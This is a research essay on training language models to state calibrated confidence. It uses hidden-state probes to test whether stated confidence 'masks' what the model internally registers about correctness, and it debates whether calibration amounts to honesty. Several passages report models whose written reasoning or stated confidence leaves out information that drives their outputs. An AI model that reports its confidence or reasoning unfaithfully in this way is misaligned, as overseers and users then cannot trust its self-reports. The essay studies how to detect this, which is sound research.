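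A simple conversion could correct much of this. Any increasing function that turns 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 fixes both errors and leaves AUROC unchanged, so the difference in ECE may be only numerical disagreement. The probe's good scale also depended on its design. It used the covariance between features, meaning how they vary together across the text. Probes that instead used attention to combine the same hidden states across tokens ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident.

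Rewards can also affect ranking and scale differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b with each of five proper scoring rules as the reward and kept everything else fixed. The Brier reward gave the best AUROC, and the logarithmic reward gave the lowest ECE.

Two signals can have the same AUROC and still carry different information. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that stated confidence and the probe are each "high" for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each has an AUROC of 0.80. If they always agree, the probe adds nothing to stated confidence. But if they are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, answers with high stated confidence are right 94% of the time when the probe is also high and only 50% of the time when it is low. The forecaster's matching AUROCs are consistent with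 either case.

Much of the probe's information seems to be about the question. A probe that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, even though it had to give all ten responses to a question the same score. One likely clue is whether the news articles contain the answer. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% when they did not. Stated confidence also depends heavily on the question. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning.

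As the researchers raised the randomness of sampling, sampled agreement (the share of responses with a question's most common answer) fell from 66% to 30%, while mean stated confidence stayed near 50%. This steadiness was reasonable on these questions, because accuracy barely changed until the randomness was very high. A model trained to match sampled agreement would have lowered its stated confidence as agreement fell, even where its answers were no less accurate.

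The gap in ranking between the probe and stated confidence is larger for the GLM models. Some of their reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which could have helped the probe. After Sarfati and colleagues excluded such responses, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and only the first was clearly above zero. The forecaster's smaller gap might result from its training, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish this. The probe and the forecaster's stated confidence may not rank equally well on unfamiliar news. On questions from Al Jazeera articles, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587, and applying an increasing function to those confidences could not raise it.

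### Removing an article from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflects the articles that influence its forecasts. They removed one article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions and compared the stated probability, the reasoning and the probe reading with the full-prompt results. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt. The probe reading still shifted by 0.065 on average in those 107 cases, and it moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them. In cases where the forecast moved by a similar amount but the reasoning also changed, the probe reading shifted by 0.088.

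The figure of 107 may be too high. The measure of how much the reasoning changed is based on overlapping words and character sequences, so it can miss a short but important edit. Chance can also move the forecast, because each stated probability was an average over only three responses. If the probabilities of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.08, so it will often exceed the 0.05 threshold by chance. If the probe was applied to the same responses, chance would tend to move its output in the same direction as the forecast.

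Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning. In these 107 cases, the stated probability responded to the missing article but the reasoning text did not, so the experiment gives evidence about what the reasoning leaves out, not about what the stated confidence leaves out. Evidence about the stated confidence would have to come from cases where removing an article changes the probe's output and the accuracy but not the stated probability. The experiment excludes those cases because it selects only forecasts that moved by more than 0.05.

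The forecaster was more open about misleading evidence. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article into the prompts for 489 questions, it adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of them. On 12 others, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

For the mathematics model, the reward is much better documented. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), following the recipe of Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. It does this eight times per question. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence *c* earns

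reward = −|c − (0.5g + 0.5 · 1[correct])|

where *g* is the share of the eight answers that are right. The target is the same mixture that CalibSFT uses for its labels. DCPO compares each of the two rewards with its group average and applies it only to its own tokens. The confidence reward therefore can't directly reinforce a deliberately wrong answer, although both parts of the response still share the model's weights.

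Ma and colleagues justify separate rewards for accuracy and calibration with a proof that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. If right responses tend to have higher confidence, making them more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, when training raises it too. Suppose half the responses to a question are right, with a confidence of 0.9, and the other half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.7. Average confidence is 0.8, which is 0.3 above accuracy. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82, but the gap shrinks to 0.22. The experiments give stronger support for separate rewards. Without the separation, average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%.

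The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with three training methods. Accuracy and ECE are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last three columns give the AUROC of stated confidence on three of those benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.566 | 0.674 | 0.612 |
| Correctness reward only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
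| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 | 0.621 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.951 |

DCPO and RLCR have similar average ECEs, so DCPO's main advantage is that it better separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs on the two AIME sets are imprecise because each set has only 30 problems, but DCPO also did better on the larger MATH-500. Including each answer's own correctness in the target mattered. With the group share alone as the target, average ECE was 0.209 and AUROC on AIME25 was 0.836.

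Even perfect training with this reward could leave out information about correctness. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach yields calibrated confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but this reward uses absolute distance, which isn't one. Absolute distance favors stating the median of the possible targets instead of their mean. Suppose half of the eight answers are right, so the target is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one. If the model gives one answer a 0.6 chance of being right and another a 0.9 chance, it maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.75 for both. RLCR's reward would favor stating 0.6 and 0.9. In practice the model can't predict exactly what share of the group is right, which makes this effect less sharp, but DCPO still offers less reward than RLCR for fine distinctions between answers to the same question.

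### The remaining gap in mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues fitted one probe to the original Qwen3-8B and another to their DCPO-trained version. Each probe's input was the hidden state just before the final answer, so it included neither the answer nor the stated confidence that followed. They tested the probes on 580 responses to problems from AIME and AMC, two mathematics competitions that the probes had not been trained on.

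| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other signal | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.143 (0.090 to 0.197) |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.064 (0.023 to 0.109) |

The gap shrank by more than half but did not close. In both rows, the best signal other than the probe was a confidence score computed from the token probabilities of the whole response. The trained model's stated confidence was also among the signals compared, so its AUROC was at most 0.865, which is at least 0.064 below the probe's. The change in the gap describes how token probabilities compare with the probe before and after training. It can't show how far stated confidence caught up, because the original model solved the problems without stating any. The trained model's prompt did ask for a stated confidence, and the two models gave different answers, so the change in the gap combines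 the effects of training, prompt and answers.

The probe's higher AUROC is better evidence of informative disagreement than the forecaster's ECE. Suppose that accuracy rises with stated confidence and that the probe adds no information beyond stated confidence. Then no ranking based on the two signals could beat ranking by stated confidence alone, so the probe's AUROC could not be higher. The measured advantage therefore implies that the probe helps predict which answers are right among those with the same stated confidence. Much of that help could again come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

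The order reversed on ECE. After the researchers adjusted stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing conversion to graded answers, it had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the unadjusted probe. (The reported difference is 0.040, more than twice the gap between these figures, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear.) An evaluator who compared only ECE after this adjustment would prefer stated confidence and miss the information that the probe adds.

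DCPO thus fits a partial form of masking. Ma and colleagues found that training reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128, which left some mismatch with correctness. Sarfati and colleagues found that informative disagreement remained in their separately trained version of the model.

The probe result also casts doubt on a claim that training for correctness damages a model's internal information about correctness. Ma and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether a model trained with the correctness reward alone had answered correctly. The classifier's AUROC on AIME24 was only 0.642, which they attribute to distorted internal representations. But its only inputs were the probabilities of likely tokens, so its low score can't show that the hidden states lack this information, and the probe on the DCPO model found a lot of it.

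### Does the probe read the model's own estimate?

A probe can provide an estimate of correctness that the model never computes, because researchers fit the probe to graded answers. Suppose a model's hidden states encode whether a problem is about geometry, and the model solves 20% of geometry problems and 80% of all others. A probe can learn from the grades to output 0.2 for geometry problems and 0.8 for the rest. But the model may represent the subject without representing its success rate on it. In that case, a stated confidence of 0.8 on a geometry problem would be too high, but the model would have no better estimate to report.

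This objection is especially strong for the forecaster. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecaster is overconfident more because it fails to report what it knows than because it lacks self-knowledge. But the probe ranked the forecaster's answers no better than stated confidence did. Its only demonstrated advantage was that its probabilities better matched how often forecasts came true, and it learned that match from the outcomes themselves. The finding that forecasts stated at 0.93 come true 70% of the time likewise describes how events turned out.

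The mathematics model's stated confidence was also trained using correctness labels, because DCPO graded every training response and rewarded the confidence that followed. Access to labels alone therefore can't explain why the probe ranks answers better than stated confidence does. The probe's ranking also depends on information in the hidden states, since probes fitted to random labels or shuffled hidden states performed at chance. However, the probe may have learned more from its labels, because it learns directly from each graded answer, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence numbers that the model happens to write.

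Probe-SD adds some support, because it shows that a model can learn to state much of the correctness information that a probe extracts, even on new questions. The model itself can therefore use this information, as an outside classifier can. But it learned to do so through further training, so the result does not establish that the original model already used this information to estimate its own correctness.

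The evidence-removal experiment comes closer to the model's own behavior. Although the probe learned only from correctness labels, its output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases when the researchers removed or inserted articles. This suggests that the probe reads something related to the forecast. But removing an article that contains the answer would lower both the chance of being right and the stated confidence, even if the model computed the stated number by a separate route. Such a route is plausible because Miao and Ungar found nearly separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence in models without calibration training. To show that the forecaster uses what the probe reads, researchers would have to change that part of the hidden state directly and check whether the stated probability changes accordingly.

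The origin of the extra information matters less to someone deciding which answers to check. If the probe identifies likely errors among answers with the same stated confidence, it is useful whether the model already had an estimate of correctness or the probe constructed one from the labels.

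## How to test a trained model for masking

Developers who train a model's confidence usually still have the version from before training, so they can compare the two to find out whether stated confidence became more informative about correctness or only better scaled. They can look for information about correctness that the stated confidence omits, check whether the model acts on the number it states, and plant an error to see whether the number changes. Researchers developed most of these tests on models without confidence training, so the results may not hold for models with it, though the test designs still apply.

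### Setting up a fair comparison

Both versions should get the same new questions in the same format, unlike in the before-and-after comparison by Yax and colleagues. Even then, the two versions will give different answers, which can change any measure of confidence. Researchers can control for this by also having both versions rate the same set of answers, half from each version. Rating a supplied answer is a slightly different task from rating one's own, so the results on each version's own answers still matter.

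The data should then be divided into three parts: one to fit the probe, one to fit the regression and any rescaling, and one for testing. All responses to the same question should go in the same part, because they share the question's difficulty and a probe could learn to recognize the question.

### Holding stated confidence fixed

The *residual-information test* checks whether a signal that training did not use predicts correctness among answers with the same stated confidence. In the hundred-question example, the trained model states 0.6 for every answer. The probe splits these answers into a group of 60 with 54 right and a group of 40 with 6 right. If the probe added no information, both groups would be right about 60% of the time, and their accuracies would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. They actually differ by 0.75.

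Real stated confidence takes several values and real probe readings take many, so researchers need a regression. They fit two models of correctness and compare them on the test questions:

logit Pr(correct) = α_c

logit Pr(correct) = α_c + β·s

Here logit *p* is ln(p/(1 − p)), *s* is the logit of the probe reading, and α_c is a separate constant for each stated value *c*. If including β improves predictions on new questions, the probe adds information. In the example, the log odds of being right are ln(54/6) ≈ 2.20 in one group and ln(6/34) ≈ −1.73 in the other. These are exactly the logits of 0.9 and 0.15, so β is 1 and α is 0. The average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) falls from 0.67 to 0.36.

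In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of comparison for linguistic properties. They fit one probe to a baseline and another to the baseline plus a hidden state, then subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. The older practice was to compare a probe on the hidden state alone with one on the baseline alone. That can miss information, because a hidden state might contain only what the baseline lacks and still predict worse overall. In the upper layer of ELMo, an early language model, they measured 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond word identity with the new method, compared with 0.16 bits with the old one. Comparing a probe's AUROC with that of stated confidence has the same weakness as the older practice.

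The Brier score gives another way to see the result. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the reliability term from before. *Grouping loss* comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Irreducible loss would remain even if the model stated every answer's true chance. If the probe's two values are the true chances, the example gives:

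| Confidence report | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all (before training) | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 for all (after training) | 0 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 or 0.3 (alternative outcome) | 0.015 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.12 |

Training that only corrects the scale reduces calibration loss but does not change grouping loss. The alternative report has a small calibration error but still passes the residual-information test, because its two values already identify the probe's two groups.

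Chen and colleagues found the problem in real models that they had not trained to state confidence. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by agreement among samples. Confidence was close to accuracy over all the answers. The match was also satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss on birth dates was under 2% of the Brier score. A small average loss can hide large errors for some groups, so researchers should check the groups as well as the average.

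### Controls for the residual-information test

A probe can find patterns in noise, especially when it has many inputs and few graded answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) describes *control tasks*, which replace the real labels with random ones that only the probe itself can learn. A probe's *selectivity* is the difference between its performance on the real task and on the control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that nonlinear probes may do well by memorizing surface patterns, and that it is less clear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences.

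Researchers can shuffle the correctness labels among answers with the same stated confidence and refit the probe. This preserves the accuracy at each confidence level, so the new probe can learn that accuracy but can't learn to distinguish correct from incorrect answers within a level. Any gain of the new probe over stated confidence is an artifact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied the same idea to hidden states from different positions in a chain of thought, shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than the success rate at each position.

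Shuffling labels among responses to the same question tests whether a probe does more than recognize hard questions. If that is all it does, it should perform about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. If it performs better with the real labels, it also distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

The trained model needs a newly fitted probe, because training may have moved the information in its hidden states. An old probe could then miss information that is still there. The overall similarity that Guo and colleagues measured at the confidence digit doesn't rule this out. The new probe should have the same design and the same number of graded answers as the one for the untrained model.

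A test for masking also needs rescaling, because a gap that disappears after rescaling was only numerical disagreement. This may be true of the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied. In the regression, the constants α_c rescale automatically by giving each stated value its actual accuracy, but comparisons of ECE need a separate step. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) applied Platt scaling to several confidence signals, and four signals based on a model's outputs reached ECEs of 0.016 to 0.037. This made them much more competitive with hidden-state probes, although a linear probe still had the lowest Brier score. Comparing ECE before rescaling would have overstated the probes' advantage.

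Finally, researchers should run the same test on the untrained model and record the resolution of stated confidence both times. The combination matters more than either result alone:

| Resolution of stated confidence | Gain from the other signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls to about zero | Stated confidence now includes the signal's information |
| Rises | Falls, but some remains | Training improved the report but left information out |
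| Unchanged | Unchanged | Training changed only the scale |
| Unchanged | Falls to about zero | The probe can no longer read the information |

The last row is easy to mistake for success. Suppose the model states 0.6 for every answer and a new probe adds no information. This isn't masking, because no informative disagreement remains, but the stated confidence is still useless for choosing among answers. Training may have erased the information or moved it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

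### Whether the model acts on its stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence describes something the model uses, it should help predict the model's behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 factual questions in four models. Each model first chose among four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted it with temperature scaling, and asked the model in a separate pass to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-level verbal scale. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

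The table shows the correlation between the two confidence signals and how well each separated right from wrong answers. The last two columns show how much adding each signal to the other improved predictions of abstention, measured by a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the predictions are useless and 1 when they are perfect.

| Model | Correlation | AUROC, stated | AUROC, answer probability | Gain from stated | Gain from answer probability |
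|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The signals were only moderately related, and each helped predict abstention in all four models. This held after the researchers accounted for question difficulty, wording and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, and also after they rescaled stated confidence to match accuracy. In another experiment, they told the models to abstain below a given confidence threshold. Both signals still helped predict abstention, although DeepSeek's stated confidence added only 0.002.

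Steering Gemma's hidden states from low toward high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, which shows that confidence can cause the choice to abstain as well as predict it. The hidden states just before the answer also predicted abstention beyond what both confidence signals captured (AUROC 0.77). But the extra information about correctness in those states did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51, about chance). So even if hidden states predict a model's choices better than its stated confidence does, the stated confidence may not be omitting information about correctness.

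None of these models had confidence training. Repeating the experiment before and after such training would show whether the model's new stated confidence still predicts abstention. If it no longer does, the stated confidence may no longer be linked to whatever determines the model's choices.

Training toward correctness could also weaken the link between stated confidence and behavior by making stated confidence a better estimate of correctness. Kumaran took the stated confidence of four models, again without confidence training, and removed the part that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Removing the part of answer probability that stated confidence could predict left a signal that predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Training toward correctness could therefore remove the part of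 stated confidence that reflects only commitment, even though that part helps predict behavior.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by using the model's decision to abstain as the other signal in the residual-information test. Suppose the model that states 0.6 for all 100 answers later withholds 30 of them. If 6 of the 30 withheld answers are right (20%) and 54 of the 70 kept answers are right (77%), the model's choices contain information about correctness that its stated confidence omits. If both groups were equally accurate, a weak link between stated confidence and the choices would be much less worrying.

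A mismatch between stated confidence and behavior can also come from a poor decision rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that neither stated confidence nor the choice to abstain changed significantly. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, then answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold rises from 0.09 at a penalty of 0.1 to 0.99 at a penalty of 100, so a sensible model would abstain far more often at the higher penalty. At high penalties, the models scored far below a policy that abstained according to their own stated confidence, so in this case stated confidence was more useful than behavior.

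Success at a task also does not show that the model's confidence is sound. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can win a game while holding a confidently wrong belief about the game's hidden state. An evaluation that scores only outcomes would miss this problem.

### Planting a known error

Researchers can be surer of what a model has detected if they insert an error themselves than if they rely on ordinary questions. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, did this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a result ten times too large, and let the model continue. They compared clean and corrupted versions of the same problem, which kept its difficulty constant.

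The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode. A linear probe separated clean from corrupted problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, while the best signal from token probabilities never exceeded 0.70. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at either value.

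The probe result held up under two controls. When Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem out of the fitting data, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they fitted the probe to four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth, the AUROC never fell below 0.91. So the probe had not simply memorized particular problems or one type of error.

But the same probe could not predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong (its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). Stated confidence is supposed to reflect whether the final answer is right. The study therefore shows that a model's hidden states can register an error its stated confidence misses, but it doesn't show that they contain information about the answer's correctness that the stated confidence lacks.

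The failure to predict wrong answers is uncertain. The models solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most answers were wrong with or without the planted error. The reported percentages for the Qwen3 model are consistent with 86 problems per condition. With that many problems, the typical loss of 4 to 8 percentage points is a net change of only about three to seven answers.

Goel and colleagues kept the models' weights frozen and gave them no confidence training. Testing a trained model with their design requires problems it usually solves and errors that often change its final answer. Suppose a planted error lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.3. If the model is well calibrated in both conditions, its average confidence should also fall by 0.5. A model that states 0.55 in both conditions would have an ECE of zero on an equal mix of clean and corrupted problems, even though its confidence doesn't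 respond to the error. If the model's confidence did fall before training, say from 0.95 to 0.80, then training has removed a useful response along with the overconfidence.

Removing evidence from a forecaster's prompt is a similar test if researchers also measure the change in accuracy. But only direct changes to hidden states, such as swapping them between answers, can show what produces the stated number. In the arithmetic study, regenerating the corrupted step reduced the share of cases in which the probe flagged an error from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. The probe may therefore have detected something other than what made the answers wrong.

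### False alarms

Stated confidence can omit information because the model uses round numbers. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a number by at most 0.05, so it can add at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to a calibrated model's Brier score, too little to explain the grouping loss of 0.135 in the example. But many models use far fewer values, even after the training that Wang and colleagues studied. The omitted information then matters to users, even if the model could distinguish the answers in a finer format. Where token probabilities are available, researchers can average over all the numbers the model might have stated. If the other signal no longer improves predictions once this average is used, the coarse format was the problem.

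A model's stated confidence can also vary from run to run. If the model rates the same answer 0.5 in one run and 0.9 in another, a probe may add information just because it is steadier. Averaging several ratings reduces this effect. Users still see only one rating, though, so the noise is still a flaw in the stated confidence even when it isn't evidence of masking.

Grouping different stated confidences together can produce a false sign of masking. Suppose a model states 0.55 for some answers and 0.65 for others, and both values are calibrated. If an evaluator puts them in one group, any signal that tracks stated confidence will seem to add information within the group, because the 0.65 answers are correct more often. The evaluator can avoid this by fitting a separate constant for each exact value. If there are too many values for that, a flexible curve can replace the constants, but a straight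 line may leave errors that the other signal then appears to correct.

Probes can be miscalibrated outside the data they were fitted to. Xi and colleagues found that a probe fitted to trivia still ranked answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy. Training stated confidence to match that probe would have made the stated confidence worse. Even with a well-fitted probe, a positive residual-information test doesn't establish that the model withheld its own estimate, because the probe may have learned to produce one from the graded answers.

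### Missed cases

A negative result depends on the signal and the amount of data. Researchers need about 400 answers at the same stated confidence for a difference of 10 percentage points between two equal groups to be two standard errors above chance, assuming about 60% of the answers are right. Repeated responses to the same question count for less because their outcomes are related.

Estimates of grouping loss are limited too. *Beyond calibration* (2022) divides answers into groups with a decision tree and measures how much accuracy differs between groups with the same confidence. This gives only a lower bound, because a tree can't capture every pattern. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule out a problem, though a high one is good evidence of it. Chen and colleagues gave their tree hidden states from the question alone, so it could not separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

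The signals may also be wrong together, as when the model repeats a wrong answer and the probe rates it highly. The trained model's stated confidence may follow a different signal on unfamiliar topics, so the test questions should include subjects, formats and difficulty levels absent from training.

### Testing through a text interface

An outside evaluator without access to hidden states can run the residual-information test by using agreement among sampled answers as the other signal. The evaluator needs graded questions and several answers to each. Features of the question, such as the popularity or nationality of the people involved, can also be used as the signal. If a model gets the birth dates of Indian and Chinese people wrong much more often than those of French people at the same stated confidence, users should know, whether or not the model represents that difference.

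Behavior tests also work through text. In the Delegate Game, from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model either answers a question or passes it on, so its choice reveals its confidence. In most cases in that study, self-reported confidence was more closely related to surface cues of difficulty than these choices were. An evaluator can compare the choices with both correctness and the model's stated confidence. The model should make the choice in a separate conversation that doesn't show its stated confidence, or it may act consistently with what it wrote.

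Testing with planted errors requires only a prompt that contains a wrong intermediate step and a matching clean prompt. Another test, which needs no answer key, is to sum the model's confidence over mutually exclusive answers. But outsiders often can't query the version from before confidence training, and an older public release is a poor substitute because its developer may have changed much else. Without that version, they can find information missing from the model's stated confidence but can't tell whether confidence training caused the omission. Even if every text-only test finds nothing, a probe might still find information about correctness in the hidden states that isn't reflected in the model's stated confidence or its choices.

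## Does matching one target make a model more honest?

The tests for masking can show that a model's stated confidence leaves out information about whether its answers are right. Whether that makes the report dishonest depends on what honesty requires. The argument against treating a match with the target as honesty has four premises:

1. An honest report of confidence expresses the speaker's own estimate.
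2. Training toward a target guarantees, at most, that stated confidence matches the target.
3. Other signals from the same model may still disagree with the target.
4. Nothing shows that the target alone is the model's estimate.

A match with the target therefore does not establish that the report is honest. The argument doesn't imply that the trained model is dishonest, since all four premises could be true of a model that reports its estimate perfectly. It would still work without the premise about other signals, but that premise makes the conclusion matter, because if every signal agreed, it would make little difference which one counted as the model's estimate.

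### Accuracy or sincerity

Weather forecasting has the same ambiguity. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgment (consistency), match what happens (quality), or benefit the people who use it (value). Suppose a forecaster privately thinks that rain is 90% likely on each of 100 days but announces 70%, and it rains on 70 of them. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but none expresses her judgment. The argument above equates honesty with consistency, whereas training for correctness aims at quality.

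Proper scoring rules are supposed to connect matching a target with honesty. A forecaster whose pay depends on her Brier score expects to earn the most by announcing her real judgment. But this assumes that she already has a judgment and chooses her announcement based on it. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to do either. It strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring numbers, which may be an estimate or only a habit of stating lower numbers for certain kinds of questions.

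Some developers define honesty as accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* writes its goal as an equation in which the model's confidence on a question equals the expected accuracy of its answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, want models to be "honest communicators" instead of "good test-takers". A good test-taker guesses whenever it has any chance of being right, while an honest communicator answers only if that chance reaches a threshold the user chooses. One of their rewards is the same as RLCR's, so on this view the training that Damani and colleagues present as calibration training is also training in honesty.

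This definition is useful to users, because someone deciding whether to believe the answer "York" gains little from a stated confidence of 85 that is sincere but much too high. It also excludes the model that states 0.6 for all hundred answers, since the equation requires a match on every question. But an outside program with good records of the model's results could also satisfy the equation, and nobody would call its output the model's honest report.

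Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a better reason to link accuracy with honesty. They treat calibration as a model's faithful description of its own behavior. The model gives the probability that it will answer a question correctly, then answers it several times, and a proper score compares that probability with the share of right answers. If "0.7" means "I get this question right seven times in ten", whether that is true depends on how often the model answers correctly, not on any inner estimate. A person who says "I usually oversleep" can likewise be right without consulting an inner estimate.

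However, such descriptions can be true but uninformative. Pres and colleagues distinguish statements about a general property, such as being about 70% accurate in mathematics, from comparisons, such as being more confident on one question than on another. The flat 0.6 correctly describes the model's overall accuracy but can't be used to compare its answers. An accurate self-description also doesn't have to come from self-knowledge, since Ashuach and colleagues found that one model's hidden states often predict whether another model is correct as well as the other model's own hidden states do.

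Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that honesty concerns the model's internal state. They want each hedge to match the model's uncertainty about that answer. If the model is truly confident but wrong, they call the error an "honest mistake", which only more knowledge can fix. They compare trusting such a model to trusting a doctor who isn't omniscient but reliably distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

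They argue in part that current models can't be expected to avoid errors altogether. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. A model can report its uncertainty without separating correct answers from errors so sharply. But in their account, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, whereas most users would take it to mean that the answer is probably right.

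In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These requirements conflict when the model's estimate is poor. If the model's estimate is 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.6 is accurate, but 0.9 is sincere. The model can meet both only if its estimate moves to 0.6.

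### The forecaster who learns to say 70%

A forecaster feels certain about 100 forecasts a year and is right about 70 of them. After seeing her results, she learns to say 70% whenever she feels certain. Does she now believe these forecasts have a 70% chance of being right, or has she only changed what she says?

The forecaster's announcements can't show whether she has changed her mind or only her wording, because they are the same either way, but her bets might. Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $1 if her forecast comes true. If she believes the chance is 70%, she should pay at most 70 cents. If she still pays 95 cents, she is nearly certain despite saying "70%", and she loses an average of 25 cents per ticket if 70% is accurate. If she stops at 70 cents, she seems to have changed her mind.

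She may also still feel certain but judge, knowing her record, that the forecast has a 70% chance of coming true. Her 70% estimate is then sincere, although it doesn't match her feeling. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. So if a model's old internal signal stays high after training, that alone doesn't show that the model misreports its estimate, because the signal may have become one input to a better estimate.

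This weakens one of Eikema and colleagues' objections to correctness training, that it adds new knowledge of the task and may discard the model's original beliefs. A model that lost its old beliefs this way would be like the forecaster who changed her mind, and its new reports could be honest. The loss matters to someone who wants to know what the original model believed, but it isn't misreporting. Their stronger objection is that calibration concerns error rates over a whole dataset, so a model can look calibrated while misstating its beliefs, like the forecaster who says 70% and pays 95 cents.

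Guo and colleagues are more optimistic and describe training as exposing a self-assessment that the model already has. Miao and Ungar likewise suggest asking how to correct the model's readout instead of how to teach it calibration. On this view, the forecaster had doubts all along and feedback taught her to voice them, so training would do more than match a number to a target. But Guo and colleagues assume that the hidden states carry such a self-assessment, and their measurements also fit a learned correction. If the forecaster's doubts were informative, she would also tend to give lower numbers for the 30 forecasts that fail instead of saying 70% every time.

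### The silent editor

Now suppose the forecaster learns nothing from her results. She keeps submitting 95%, and her editor, who has tracked her record, prints 70% under her name. Readers get a well-calibrated forecast, but it is the editor's estimate and a false report of what the forecaster thinks.

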